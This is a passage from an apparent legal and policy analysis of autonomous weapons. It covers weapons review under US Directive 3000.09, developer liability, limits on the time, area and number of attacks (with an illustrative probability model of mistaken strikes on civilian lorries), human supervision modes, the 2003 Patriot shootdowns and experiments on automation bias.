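Unlike an artillery shell, which changes little from year to year, a munition may behave quite differently after a software update than it did when it was reviewed. The ICRC holds that a modification that alters how a weapon functions needs a new review, but states have not agreed how large the change must be. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 means editing only one number, but in the table it triples the number of civilian lorries attacked. If every update needed a full review, however, an army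 might spend months using a version it knew to be less accurate.

A munition that keeps learning in use is even harder to review, because its software changes after the lawyers have examined it. One solution is to forbid learning in the field. The munitions only collect data, and engineers retrain the software at a base, test it and release it as a new version. Reviewers can then examine each fixed version, although the system adapts more slowly. Another option is to approve the learning process within limits, for example by allowing the munition to narrow its target profile but never widen it. Reviewers would then have to be confident about every state the software might reach, and ordinary testing cannot justify that confidence.

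### Directive 3000.09 step by step

The directive covers weapons of the US Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War. It does not ban autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has no formal definition. According to Just Security, American diplomats defended its vagueness in 2016 by arguing that the right level varies with the circumstances.

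The process begins with a decision about whether a proposed weapon needs approval from senior officials. Several kinds do not:

- weapons intended to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vessels or vehicles against sudden attack by engaging objects, which would cover the Phalanx in its usual role;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way; and
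- some non-lethal weapons for use against equipment.

A type of vehicle is not a specific group, as in the GGE's understandings, so the munition that searches a road for military lorries needs senior approval.

That approval comes in two stages. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. They verify that the design allows for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. If the weapon cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area, it must end the attack or get input from an operator. There must also be plans for testing, and lawyers must have completed a preliminary review.

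Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research, and the officials review evidence instead of plans. They need results from tests under realistic conditions, including possible enemy attempts to deceive the weapon. They also check the training, the controls, the completed legal review, and whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

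After that, the service that owns the weapon must monitor it and test later changes. A modified version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that officials approved. Testers would have to examine a change such as lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80, but because "substantially" is open to interpretation, the programme's managers could argue that the algorithm is the same and needs no new approval. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review.

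The exemption for operator-selected targets also causes problems. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against tanks seen twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then search for individual tanks, and whether the commander would be responsible for an unlawful strike if they did. The exemption also depends on how the department intends to use a weapon, whereas the GGE's characterisation depends on what the weapon can do. A drone that could choose its own targets, but whose operators always approve them, might be exempt from the American senior review and still fall within paragraph 25.

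### How far the review works in practice

Outsiders know little about the results because Pentagon officials do not discuss which weapons have gone through the process, as DefenseScoop (2023) reported. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the United States does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, but the text contains no such rule, and officials could have approved such a weapon without announcing it. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for transparent reviews and few waivers, and noted that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones. Congress has since required notification of waivers and extended earlier requirements to legal reviews, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws.

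The department also may not have enough people to check its own work. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on the department's use of AI. According to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that officials acknowledge weapons and other projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines. Because the directive makes consistency with the department's AI principles a condition of approval, these problems weaken the assurance that an approval gives.

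The 2023 text did not change in 2025, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) still described its requirements in March 2026. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. In July, Just Security described the update as pending. It is not clear whether the department met the 3 September deadline.

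In a letter to the defence secretary a week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) expressed concern about the speed and asked how the department would manage the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for a wider definition of autonomous weapons, under which software that selects targets and directs drones would itself count as one. If such software at headquarters chose the wrong target, a review of the munition alone would not examine the software that made the mistake.

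The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished in June. The bill would write the review process into law and require weapons to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses. Such records would help an investigator find out why the munition selected the flour lorry. But the bill relies heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

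### Whether developers can be liable

If the engineers set the threshold at 0.60 to make the munition look effective in a sales demonstration, and it hit the flour lorry because of that setting, they arguably contributed more to the driver's death than the commander did. But they finished their work in peacetime and knew nothing about this road, so they lacked the purpose that the Rome Statute requires of someone who provides the means for a crime.

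Other courts have required less. Under the ICTY's case law, an accomplice was liable for giving substantial help while knowing that it assisted a crime, even without sharing the criminal's purpose. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from a firm that had supplied Zyklon B, the poison gas that the SS used to murder prisoners at Auschwitz. The court convicted the owner, Bruno Tesch, and his deputy of supplying the gas while knowing how it was used. It acquitted a technician, Joachim Drosihn, who had no influence over the sales. The munition's engineers had control, as Tesch did, because they could have raised the threshold, but unlike him they did not know what the customer was doing.

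Complicity, like command responsibility, requires a crime by somebody else, and there is none if the commander lacked the mental element. But Article 25 of the Rome Statute also covers someone who commits a crime through another person, even if that person is not criminally responsible. An engineer who secretly programmed the munition to attack civilian lorries during a war could therefore be guilty even if the commander suspected nothing.

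Setting the threshold carelessly looks much more like negligence, but negligence is not enough for the war crimes in question. National law on manslaughter or defective products might apply, subject to the immunities that protect American manufacturers. A claimant or prosecutor would still have to show what a careful engineer would have done and who failed to do it. One person may have labelled the images, another trained the software and a third proposed the 0.60 threshold, which a manager approved before the ministry accepted the test results. Formal review helps because it requires particular officials to approve the weapon and should leave a record of the error rates they accepted, although the driver's family cannot use that record if the state keeps it secret.

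Developers are more exposed to criminal liability if they keep working on the weapon during the war, because they are then closer to the harm in time and know more about it. Suppose the company receives data from every strike and sends out new software each month. Once the munition has hit a fifth flour lorry, the company knows that it makes this mistake at a threshold of 0.60. Engineers who then leave the threshold alone cannot say that they acted before the conflict or had no warning, though a prosecutor would still need to prove the other elements of a crime. Frequent updates also make a single legal review inadequate.

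A claim based on the state's own duty to review does not require finding a guilty individual. But if the state skipped the review, a claimant seeking reparation for the driver's death must connect that breach to the death by showing that a proper review would probably have led to a higher threshold or a ban on using the munition on busy roads. If the state carried out a review and its lawyers saw that the munition attacked 45 civilian lorries in 900, the file proves that the state knew, which would support a claim that it failed to take feasible precautions in the attack. A claim against the United States or Israel based on the duty to review would have to rest on customary law, and lawyers disagree about whether custom includes such a duty.

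### Limits that a developer sets by contract

A developer can try to keep some control after delivery by restricting how the customer may use its product. In February 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over issues including the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Just Security cites the dispute as evidence that arguments about definitions are no longer limited to specialists.

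The June memorandum sides with the government on the general question. According to the White House, agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that the military relies on, unless the government knows and approves. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, including this one, though waivers of up to a year are possible. The text does not explicitly mention limits on use, and a company that only forbids some uses on paper may be unable to prevent them in practice. But the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads it as ordering an end to contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products.

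The government's case is partly about reliability, since a supplier that could switch off a system during a war would have power over the operation without being in the chain of command. CSIS similarly argues that the military should own the software that directs its drones, so that it does not depend on a chief executive's decisions. A developer can reply that it may know better than its customer what the software cannot do reliably. If it has found that its model confuses types of vehicle, a ban on using the model to select targets is a safety limit as well as a statement of the company's values.

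The control such a clause gives depends on the product. A company that runs a model on its own servers may be able to detect a forbidden use and cut off access. If the model runs on a processor inside a munition, the maker has only the customer's promise, unless it builds the limit into the software. If the customer breaks that promise, the maker can sue for breach of contract, but the driver's family normally could not, because it is not a party to the contract.

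A restriction can still matter in a later case about the driver's death. A ministry that insisted on removing a clause against use on mixed roads would struggle to argue that nobody had warned it. If the company gives up any power to limit or stop the munition, it has a stronger argument that the state alone controlled how the munition was used. But if it keeps that power and does nothing after learning of repeated strikes on civilian lorries, a court may ask why.

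## Control through limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks

The commander does not choose which lorry the munition hits, but does set the munition's operating limits before launch. These limits restrict a munition designed for roads in general to an attack on one road on one morning. They also make the legal judgement manageable. According to the ICRC, the user must assess every possible strike in advance, and nobody can do so unless strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

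### The four operating limits

Limiting the types of target stops the munition from attacking whatever else is on the road. The operator sets this limit by choosing which target profiles to load. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by SIPRI and the ICRC, suggests adding a list of objects and places that the weapon must not strike, such as schools, hospitals and areas where civilians are likely to be.

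This limit fails when a protected object looks like a target. For example, a requisitioned lorry still looks like one after the army has returned it to its owner. The enemy can also exploit the target profile by moving ammunition in bakers' vans or parking decoys beside the road.

A time limit keeps the commander's information from going out of date while the munition is still searching. A clock inside the munition can end the search, or an operator can switch the munition off by radio. Fuel sets an outer limit, which for the Harpy is two and a half hours. The radio command fails if the enemy jams the link, while the clock still works but cannot end the search early if refugees enter the area. Designers must also decide what happens when the time is up, because a live warhead in a field endangers whoever finds it. If users cannot deactivate a weapon, the ICRC wants it to destroy or neutralise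 itself, with a backup that shuts it down.

A commander can also obey a time limit while defeating its purpose. If a commander launches sixteen munitions one after another, each limited to half an hour, and never looks at the road again, the result is an eight-hour search.

An area limit keeps the munition away from places that nobody has checked. The munition can compare its position with a programmed boundary and turn back, shut down or destroy itself if it crosses the line. If the boundary depends on satellite navigation, a false signal can lead the munition outside it without the software detecting the violation. If programmers apply the boundary only to the munition's own position and not to its targets, the munition may detect a lorry two kilometres outside the area and dive at it. A gun on a fixed mount is easier to confine because it stays in one place.

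A cap on the number of attacks limits how much harm a mistake can do before a person notices it. A loitering munition has one warhead, so the cap is the number of munitions the commander launches. A drone that carries several missiles needs software that counts its attacks. A cap is harder to enforce across a swarm. If ten munitions may each attack once and have no contact with one another, the commander has authorised ten attacks. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions provides a precedent for such a cap. It exempts a weapon from its ban only if, among other conditions, the weapon has fewer than ten submunitions and each can engage a single target object and destroy or deactivate itself.

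The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 leaves limits on time and area to commanders, since it ties them to what commanders and operators intend. The defence analyst Paul Scharre (2023) points out that the limit on area was new in the 2023 version, which also requires measures that "provide sufficient confidence" where the earlier text had the stricter word "ensure". A June bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would put limits on time and area into statute. But an eight-hour search would satisfy the time limit in either text if the commander intended it to last that long.

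### The lorry case in figures

The effect of the limits depends on the traffic and the munition's error rate. The figures that follow are invented. Six civilian lorries an hour cross the search area, and the munition has a 1% chance of wrongly attacking each one, its error rate at a threshold of 0.80 in the earlier table. The commander keeps one munition over the road throughout, launching another whenever one attacks or runs out of fuel.

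Multiplying the rate, the time and the chance of error gives the average number of wrongful attacks, which is 6 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.03 in half an hour and 6 × 8 × 0.01 = 0.48 in eight hours. A Poisson model, the standard description of independent chance events that occur at a steady average rate, converts this average into the probability of at least one wrongful attack:

P = 1 − exp(−rate × time × error)

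The result is about 3% for half an hour and 38% for eight hours.

Military engineers use the same kind of model. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) applies it to munitions that search for vehicles by themselves, using the area searched instead of time. In that analysis, a false attack matters mainly because it uses up a munition that could have attacked a real target.

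| Limits and traffic | Chance of at least one wrongful attack |
|---|---|
| Half an hour | 3% |
| Two hours | 11% |
| Eight hours | 38% |
| Eight hours in a smaller area, with two civilian lorries an hour instead of six | 15% |
| Eight hours, stopping after one attack, with two military lorries an hour | 3% |
| Eight hours, stopping after one attack, with no military lorries | 38% |

A smaller area reduces the risk only if it contains less civilian traffic. Halving the stretch of road achieves little if the same six lorries still use the remaining half. But if four of the six use only a side road to a flour mill, excluding that road reduces the risk from 38% to 15%. The chance of error can also vary by location. Jacques expects far fewer false attacks from a munition searching for a missile launcher in the desert than from one searching for a command van near a motorway junction.

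The effect of a cap on attacks depends on how many real targets there are. Suppose two military lorries an hour also pass, and the munition attacks nine out of ten of them. It then makes an average of 1.8 correct attacks and 0.06 wrongful ones an hour, so about one attack in 31 is wrongful. If the commander allows only one attack, it will almost certainly happen within eight hours, and the chance that it hits a civilian lorry is about 3%. But if the intelligence was wrong and no military lorries come, the munition keeps searching among civilian ones, and the risk of hitting one within eight hours is again 38%.

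A shorter search or a cap on attacks reduces wrongful attacks only by reducing attacks overall, so the proportion that are wrongful stays at one in 31. A commander who has to stop fourteen ammunition lorries therefore puts civilians at much the same risk in one long search as in many short ones, unless someone checks the road again between the short ones. To lower the proportion, the commander needs a stricter profile or threshold, or a place or hour with fewer civilian lorries for each military one.

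The model relies on the commander's estimates of traffic and error, and assumes that lorries arrive at random, that traffic is steady and that one error does not make another more likely. The last assumption is the weakest. If the civilian lorries are all of one make and the software mistakes one of them for a target, it will probably mistake the next. In an extreme case, there is a 1% chance that the profile matches every civilian lorry and a 99% chance that it matches none. The average over eight hours is still 0.48 wrongful attacks, but the likely outcome is now none, with a small chance of up to 48. A cap is then far more useful than the table suggests, because it limits how many times the munitions can repeat the mistake. Jacques expects errors to be closely linked when munitions fly the same path in the same direction, and recommends varying their routes and angles of approach.

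### Controlling the surroundings

Operating limits are one of several ways people can make an attack predictable. After a 2019 expert workshop in Stockholm, Boulanin and colleagues divided control measures into three kinds. Controls on the weapon cover its target types, when and where it operates, its effects and its fail-safe mechanisms. Controls on the environment keep civilians and the weapon apart. Controls through human–machine interaction let a person supervise the weapon and intervene.

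Their report argues that users will probably need all three kinds of control in any scenario, in proportions that depend on the circumstances. For instance, if the enemy is likely to jam the radio link, users can't count on being able to intervene, so the limits on targets and the fail-safes have to be stricter. If the weapon is to operate for a long time, it needs a narrower profile and a smaller area.

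Navies and air forces control the environment by declaring exclusion zones and warning civilian ships and aircraft to stay out. On land, soldiers can put up barriers and signs. These measures are hard to apply in the lorry case, because the road is under enemy control and a warning to civilian drivers would also reach the drivers of the ammunition lorries. The commander can choose a quiet hour, but this depends on traffic being as light as expected. Armies tried similar measures with landmines, fencing and marking minefields to keep civilians out, but Boulanin and colleagues conclude that this did not work, and in 1997 most states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines.

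Together, the measures should give the user "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects and real influence over what it does in the particular attack. With a half-hour limit, the commander can be 97% sure that the weapon will not hit any civilian lorry by mistake. With an eight-hour limit, that falls to 62%. Many people would consider 97% reasonable certainty and 62% too low, but the phrase does not specify a threshold between them.

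### When wide limits make an attack indiscriminate

Even a munition that has passed its legal review can be part of an indiscriminate attack if the commander sets the wrong limits.

The ICRC's test is whether one could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger a strike. The time limit this implies depends on what "expect" means. If it means "more likely than not", the commander on the road reaches the limit after about eleven and a half hours, when the chance of a wrongful attack is 50%. If it means a risk that a sensible person would take into account, half an hour may already be too long.

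The best argument against long searches is that the commander's knowledge of the area goes out of date. The proportion of wrongful attacks is a weaker argument because it is one in 31 however long the search lasts, so a court that accepted it for half an hour would need some other reason to reject it for eight hours. The ICRC also regards an attack as indiscriminate if the user does not know which objects could trigger a strike. A commander who watched the road this morning has a fair idea of what will use it in the next half hour, but not of what will use it at midnight, when a whole village may be fleeing. An attack with no end time can therefore be indiscriminate even if the munitions happen to hit only military lorries. By the same reasoning, a commander with reliable, continuous reports on the traffic could lawfully set wider limits than one without them.

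Wide limits also complicate the judgement of proportionality. Some states weigh civilian harm against the military advantage of an attack as a whole, not of each strike. The ICRC replies that even an attack as a whole must be a finite event with defined limits. Its example is a group of loitering munitions sent against the radars of one air-defence system, where each strike contributes to a single result. Strikes to stop ammunition reaching one battle might also count as a single attack. Strikes on every military lorry in a province until further notice would not, so each would have to be justified by its own military advantage.

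The Rome Statute contains no separate crime of indiscriminate attack, but the judges in *Galić* accepted that an indiscriminate attack may qualify as an attack on civilians. A prosecutor could therefore use very wide limits as evidence for a charge of attacking civilians.

### What the limits give a court

A court examining the driver's death can start from a person's decision to launch the munition. The mission file, if the army has kept it, records who that person was, when the launch took place, and what target type, time limit and boundary applied.

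Lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC treats each engagement as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, because that is the last point at which a person can be sure of making the legal judgement. It cites the CCW's protocol on mines, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine. If the attack began only when the munition detected the flour lorry, the court would have to examine a moment when nobody was making a decision.

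The court can then judge the effects that the commander could foresee at launch. If the staff expected the ammunition lorries between five and half past five in the morning but the commander allowed eight hours, the other seven and a half hours added most of the risk and hardly any military advantage. Allowing that extra time is good evidence of a failure to take feasible precautions, for which the state may be responsible. If the commander had seen the figures, it is also some evidence of recklessness, although a 38% risk is far from the practical certainty that Article 30 usually requires. If the lorries might have come at any time that day, the commander had a reason for the long search, and the case against the commander is weaker.

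Limits also help investigators tell possible causes apart. If the munition hit the flour lorry inside the boundary and before the deadline, the commander's limits allowed the strike. If it hit the lorry outside the boundary, the more likely explanations are a navigation fault, enemy interference or a programming error.

This evidence is less useful if nobody deliberately chose the limits. The planning software may offer a default time limit of eight hours, and a tired officer may accept it without thinking. The file then shows who accepted the limit and when, even though the officer never considered whether it was suitable, and the court has to ask whether the officer should have changed it.

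### The ICRC's proposed limits

The ICRC wants a treaty to set some of these limits in advance, though Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that it does not seek to ban all autonomous weapons. An ICRC advocacy paper (2026) describes a "two-tier" approach that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. The restrictions would cover the types of target and the duration, area, scale and situations of use. In its fuller list of restrictions, the ICRC would allow these weapons only where civilians and civilian objects are not present, and would require effective human supervision as far as feasible.

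In its working paper of August 2026, the ICRC objected that the draft GGE report lacked two of these elements: the ban on weapons that target people, and a clause in earlier versions of the Chair's text that restricted use "to military objectives by nature". The status of such objectives is unlikely to change between launch and strike. A lorry built for the army might qualify, but a requisitioned lorry, whose status is more likely to change, would not.

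The restriction to places without civilians would affect the lorry case even more. It would forbid sending the munition to this road while civilian lorries use it, even for half an hour and with a 3% risk. Such a rule is attractive because neither a commander nor a court has to decide how much risk is too much. A commander can apply it under pressure, and a court can enforce it by asking whether the commander knew of civilian traffic.

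A drawback of the rule is that it would forbid some attacks that present law may allow. A munition with a narrow target profile and a half-hour limit might endanger fewer civilians than shelling the road would. The ICRC acknowledges that its proposals would add to existing law, but argues that they match present practice, since armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles and radars, in places without civilians. It also holds that the duty of precautions may already require an attacker to choose a weapon that lets a person intervene, if using it is feasible and the ability to intervene would reduce civilian harm.

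### Weapons that target people

The proposed ban would cover any autonomous weapon triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any whose target profile represents a person. It would not cover the munition on the road, because that munition's target profile represents a vehicle, even though a hit is likely to kill the driver.

The ICRC mainly argues that a person's legal status can change within seconds, in ways that sensors cannot reliably detect. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may produce much the same sensor data as one who is about to shoot. Wounded soldiers may lie still, crawl towards the enemy for help or wave incoherently, and attacking them is unlawful in all of these cases. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since some states understand it as surrender and others as a request to talk. If an army released a swarm that could not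 recognise such signs, the attack might leave no survivors, and the ICRC thinks this could violate the ban on denying quarter.

Its working paper adds two dangers outside the battlefield. Police forces might adopt these weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary. Armed groups or criminals might also acquire the weapons.

Another argument is ethical and does not depend on error rates. Boulanin and colleagues quote Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who said that to let machines decide when to use force against people is "to reduce those humans to objects". They add that a soldier may show mercy when the law does not require it, but a weapon that fires on every match allows no mercy unless a supervisor has time to stop it.

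The first military objection to the ban is that an army would lose useful capabilities. Boulanin and colleagues accept that autonomous weapons can act quickly and keep operating where remote control is not viable, and both advantages apply to attacks on infantry as well as tanks. Under the ban, an army would need a working link to every uncrewed weapon it aimed at foot soldiers, even on the parts of the front where the enemy jams most heavily.

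Armies may also doubt that their enemies would comply. The ICRC observes that military powers are reluctant to give up anti-personnel mines before potential adversaries do. Autonomous weapons make the problem worse, because the same munition might attack vehicles with one target profile and people with another, and an inspector could not see the difference from outside. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, warned more generally that the UN's negotiations on regulating military AI could become "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities". China, Israel, Russia and the United States had just refused to sign a joint declaration on responsible military AI.

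A military lawyer might also argue that the ban is too broad. In a trench system that all civilians have fled, tight limits on time and area could remove most of the risk to civilians, and existing law already forbids attacks on the wounded. This is probably the best legal objection, but it does not answer the ICRC's main argument. The trench may still contain soldiers who are wounded or want to surrender, and a commander cannot protect them by limiting the area or duration of an attack. The objections about military advantage and distrust help explain why states may refuse the ban, but they are weaker as reasons to think the weapons could be used lawfully.

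The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (3 December 2026) renewed the call for a ban. Boulanin and colleagues do not call for one, but they conclude that limits on the weapon and its surroundings are unlikely to be enough when the targets are people, and that a person will probably have to supervise the weapon in all circumstances or control each attack remotely.

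## Control through supervision during the attack

A supervisor who watches the munition's video has newer information than the commander had when setting the operating limits, and may notice that a lorry the software has matched to its target profile is carrying flour sacks. If it turns out that a target is not a military objective, Additional Protocol I requires attackers to call off the attack or suspend it. A supervisor can do this only if they see the target, recognise the mistake and can stop the weapon in time.

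### Approving, vetoing and aborting

The Patriot is an American system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. *Patriot Wars* (2017), by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, describes three ways operators can supervise it. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only after an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. After launch, the operator can still abort a missile in flight.

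The munition on the road could work in similar ways. If the supervisor must approve each attack, the munition sends a picture of each match and keeps circling until the supervisor agrees, so in this mode it is not autonomous. If the supervisor has a veto, the munition sends the picture and then attacks unless the supervisor refuses within a set time. If the supervisor has only a general power to abort, they get no alert about individual lorries, but can call off a dive or end the whole mission.

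| | Approving each attack | Vetoing within a time window | General power to abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the supervisor does nothing | No attack | Attack | Attack |
| What they must see | This lorry and what is around it | The same, plus the time remaining | Where the munition is, what it has attacked and how the traffic is changing |
| What they must understand | Why the software matched this lorry, and how often such matches are wrong | The same, and that the munition will attack if they stay silent | What normal operation looks like, and which signs mean that something is wrong |
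| What they must have time to do | Check the picture, if possible against another source | Notice the alert, judge the picture and get a refusal to the munition | Notice the problem without a prompt, decide, and send the order before the next strike |

A veto can fail because it comes a few seconds too late. Suppose that 20 seconds pass between the alert and the last moment at which the munition can break off its dive. The video arrives two seconds late, the supervisor needs ten seconds to judge it, and the refusal takes one second to reach the munition. That leaves seven seconds to spare. If the supervisor looks at another screen for the first eight seconds after the video arrives, the refusal will reach the munition one second too late to save the driver.

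Requiring approval gives the supervisor more time, but an approval can go out of date. A lorry travelling at 60 km/h covers a kilometre every minute, so it may have entered a village by the time the munition dives. An approval should therefore expire after a short time, or sooner if the lorry leaves the area where the supervisor saw it.

The difference also matters to a court. A supervisor who approves an attack on the flour lorry has decided to attack that particular vehicle, and a prosecutor can ask what they saw and knew, as with any soldier who fires a weapon. Under a veto system, a supervisor who lets the attack proceed has only failed to act, and the law on omissions is unsettled. The supervisor may have agreed with the software, missed the alert or never received it, and an investigator cannot tell which without a record of what the screen showed and when.

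### Lost links and swarms

If the enemy jams the radio link, a munition that needs approval stops attacking, unless its makers have programmed it to carry on alone. A veto is more dangerous, because a munition that attacks unless the supervisor objects will also attack when the supervisor has lost contact. Designers can prevent this by letting it attack only while it receives a steady signal confirming that the link works, but the enemy can then protect its lorries with a jammer. An army that expects jamming will be tempted to let the munition attack without a link, which would end supervision and leave only the operating limits to restrain it.

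A link can also fail in part. It may carry commands but no video, so that the supervisor can abort an attack but cannot judge whether to, or it may slow down. If the video takes six seconds to arrive instead of two, and the refusal takes six instead of one, the supervisor in the earlier example needs 22 seconds and has only 20. The screen still shows a veto button, but the veto would arrive too late to stop the attack.

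With several munitions, the main limit is the supervisor's attention. With the traffic in the earlier example, one munition finds about 1.86 matches an hour. Suppose one person supervises forty munitions over forty similar roads and spends 30 seconds on each match. That makes about 74 matches and 37 minutes of work an hour, but matches arrive at random, and the chance that at least one more arrives during any 30-second check is 46%. The second match then has to wait. If the munition needs approval to strike, the lorry may get away, and if it strikes unless vetoed within 20 seconds, it may hit the lorry before the supervisor has looked.

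Some armies may prefer to have one person supervise the swarm as a group, for example by approving an attack on a convoy and leaving the munitions to divide the lorries among themselves. That approval covers lorries the supervisor has not examined, so it works more like an operating limit than like supervision of each attack.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Even a supervisor with one weapon and a good communications link may accept the software's output without checking it enough, a tendency researchers call automation bias. The best-known military examples come from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

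The first was a British Tornado, which a battery protecting an airfield in northern Kuwait shot down on 23 March, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. The software had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the battery crew to fire in self-defence. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reported that the battery crew had 60 seconds to decide. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to reach headquarters through a neighbouring battery and knew little about other air traffic. Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams died in the Tornado.

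Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so, as Hawley explains, they left the system in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby. Later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F-18 instead.

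The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, blamed the very poor performance of the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft, weak communication links, and army training that taught operators to trust the software. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq its units engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, Patriot was likely to hit a friendly aircraft eventually, even if it made errors very rarely. The board judged the missile defence itself a substantial success, but recommended giving operators more control.

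Automation bias explains the Tornado shootdown better than the F-18 one. The Tornado's crew died after operators accepted a false classification, although the poor links would have made it hard for even sceptical operators to check. In the F-18 case, the tactical director did not mean to fire, and either did not know or forgot what the order would do in automatic mode. The board also cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

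Hawley attributes both incidents to a wider failure to prepare people to supervise automated systems. After the war, a general asked him how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks this is largely impossible, because people are bad at watching for rare events, and those who seldom control a system by hand are slow to understand it when something goes wrong. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

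The lorry munition would create the same difficulty. A false match appears on average only once in about 17 hours of watching, and by then the supervisor has probably learned to trust the software.

Hawley does not oppose automatic modes, because he says people who insist on checking every target may be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack. He recommends that crews learn from experience when to trust the system, and practise on hard cases instead of rote drills. The army began teaching trainees to question the system's classifications, but in 2017 Hawley reported that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

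### Experiments on automation bias

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how often people follow bad advice, which accidents cannot show because nobody investigates the cases in which people ignored it. Their 9,000 participants, adults from nine countries, judged whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten more in which the aircraft was partly hidden and they had ten or seven seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, they then received advice that they were told came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still under test.

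Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this pattern as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident. But switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias, because it includes people who corrected a mistake after good advice.

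That survey dates from 2022. In May 2025, researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample who were of similar age and had attended university. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the results for the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores.

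The two groups failed to follow correct advice about equally often, cadets 44.4% of the time and the public 45.1%. The researchers count this as algorithm aversion, an unjustified distrust of automated advice, but these figures probably exaggerate it. The 516 cadet trials are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include cases in which a cadet had already answered correctly and the AI agreed. A cadet who kept that answer was not rejecting the advice. Kahn and colleagues also note that a refusal to switch may reflect confidence in one's first answer.

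Distrusting a system can also lead to deaths. Kahn and colleagues say that the Aegis system on the *Vincennes* correctly identified the Iranian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected its output.

The cadet results suggest that training may help, but the comparison cannot prove it. Cadets differ from the public in many ways besides training, and the two surveys were three years apart, a period in which many people started using AI. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap matters little because the aircraft task has not changed. Encouragingly, the cadets switched almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, whereas the description made little difference to the comparison group. But a supervisor who responds to such descriptions will misjudge the adviser if the descriptions are inaccurate.

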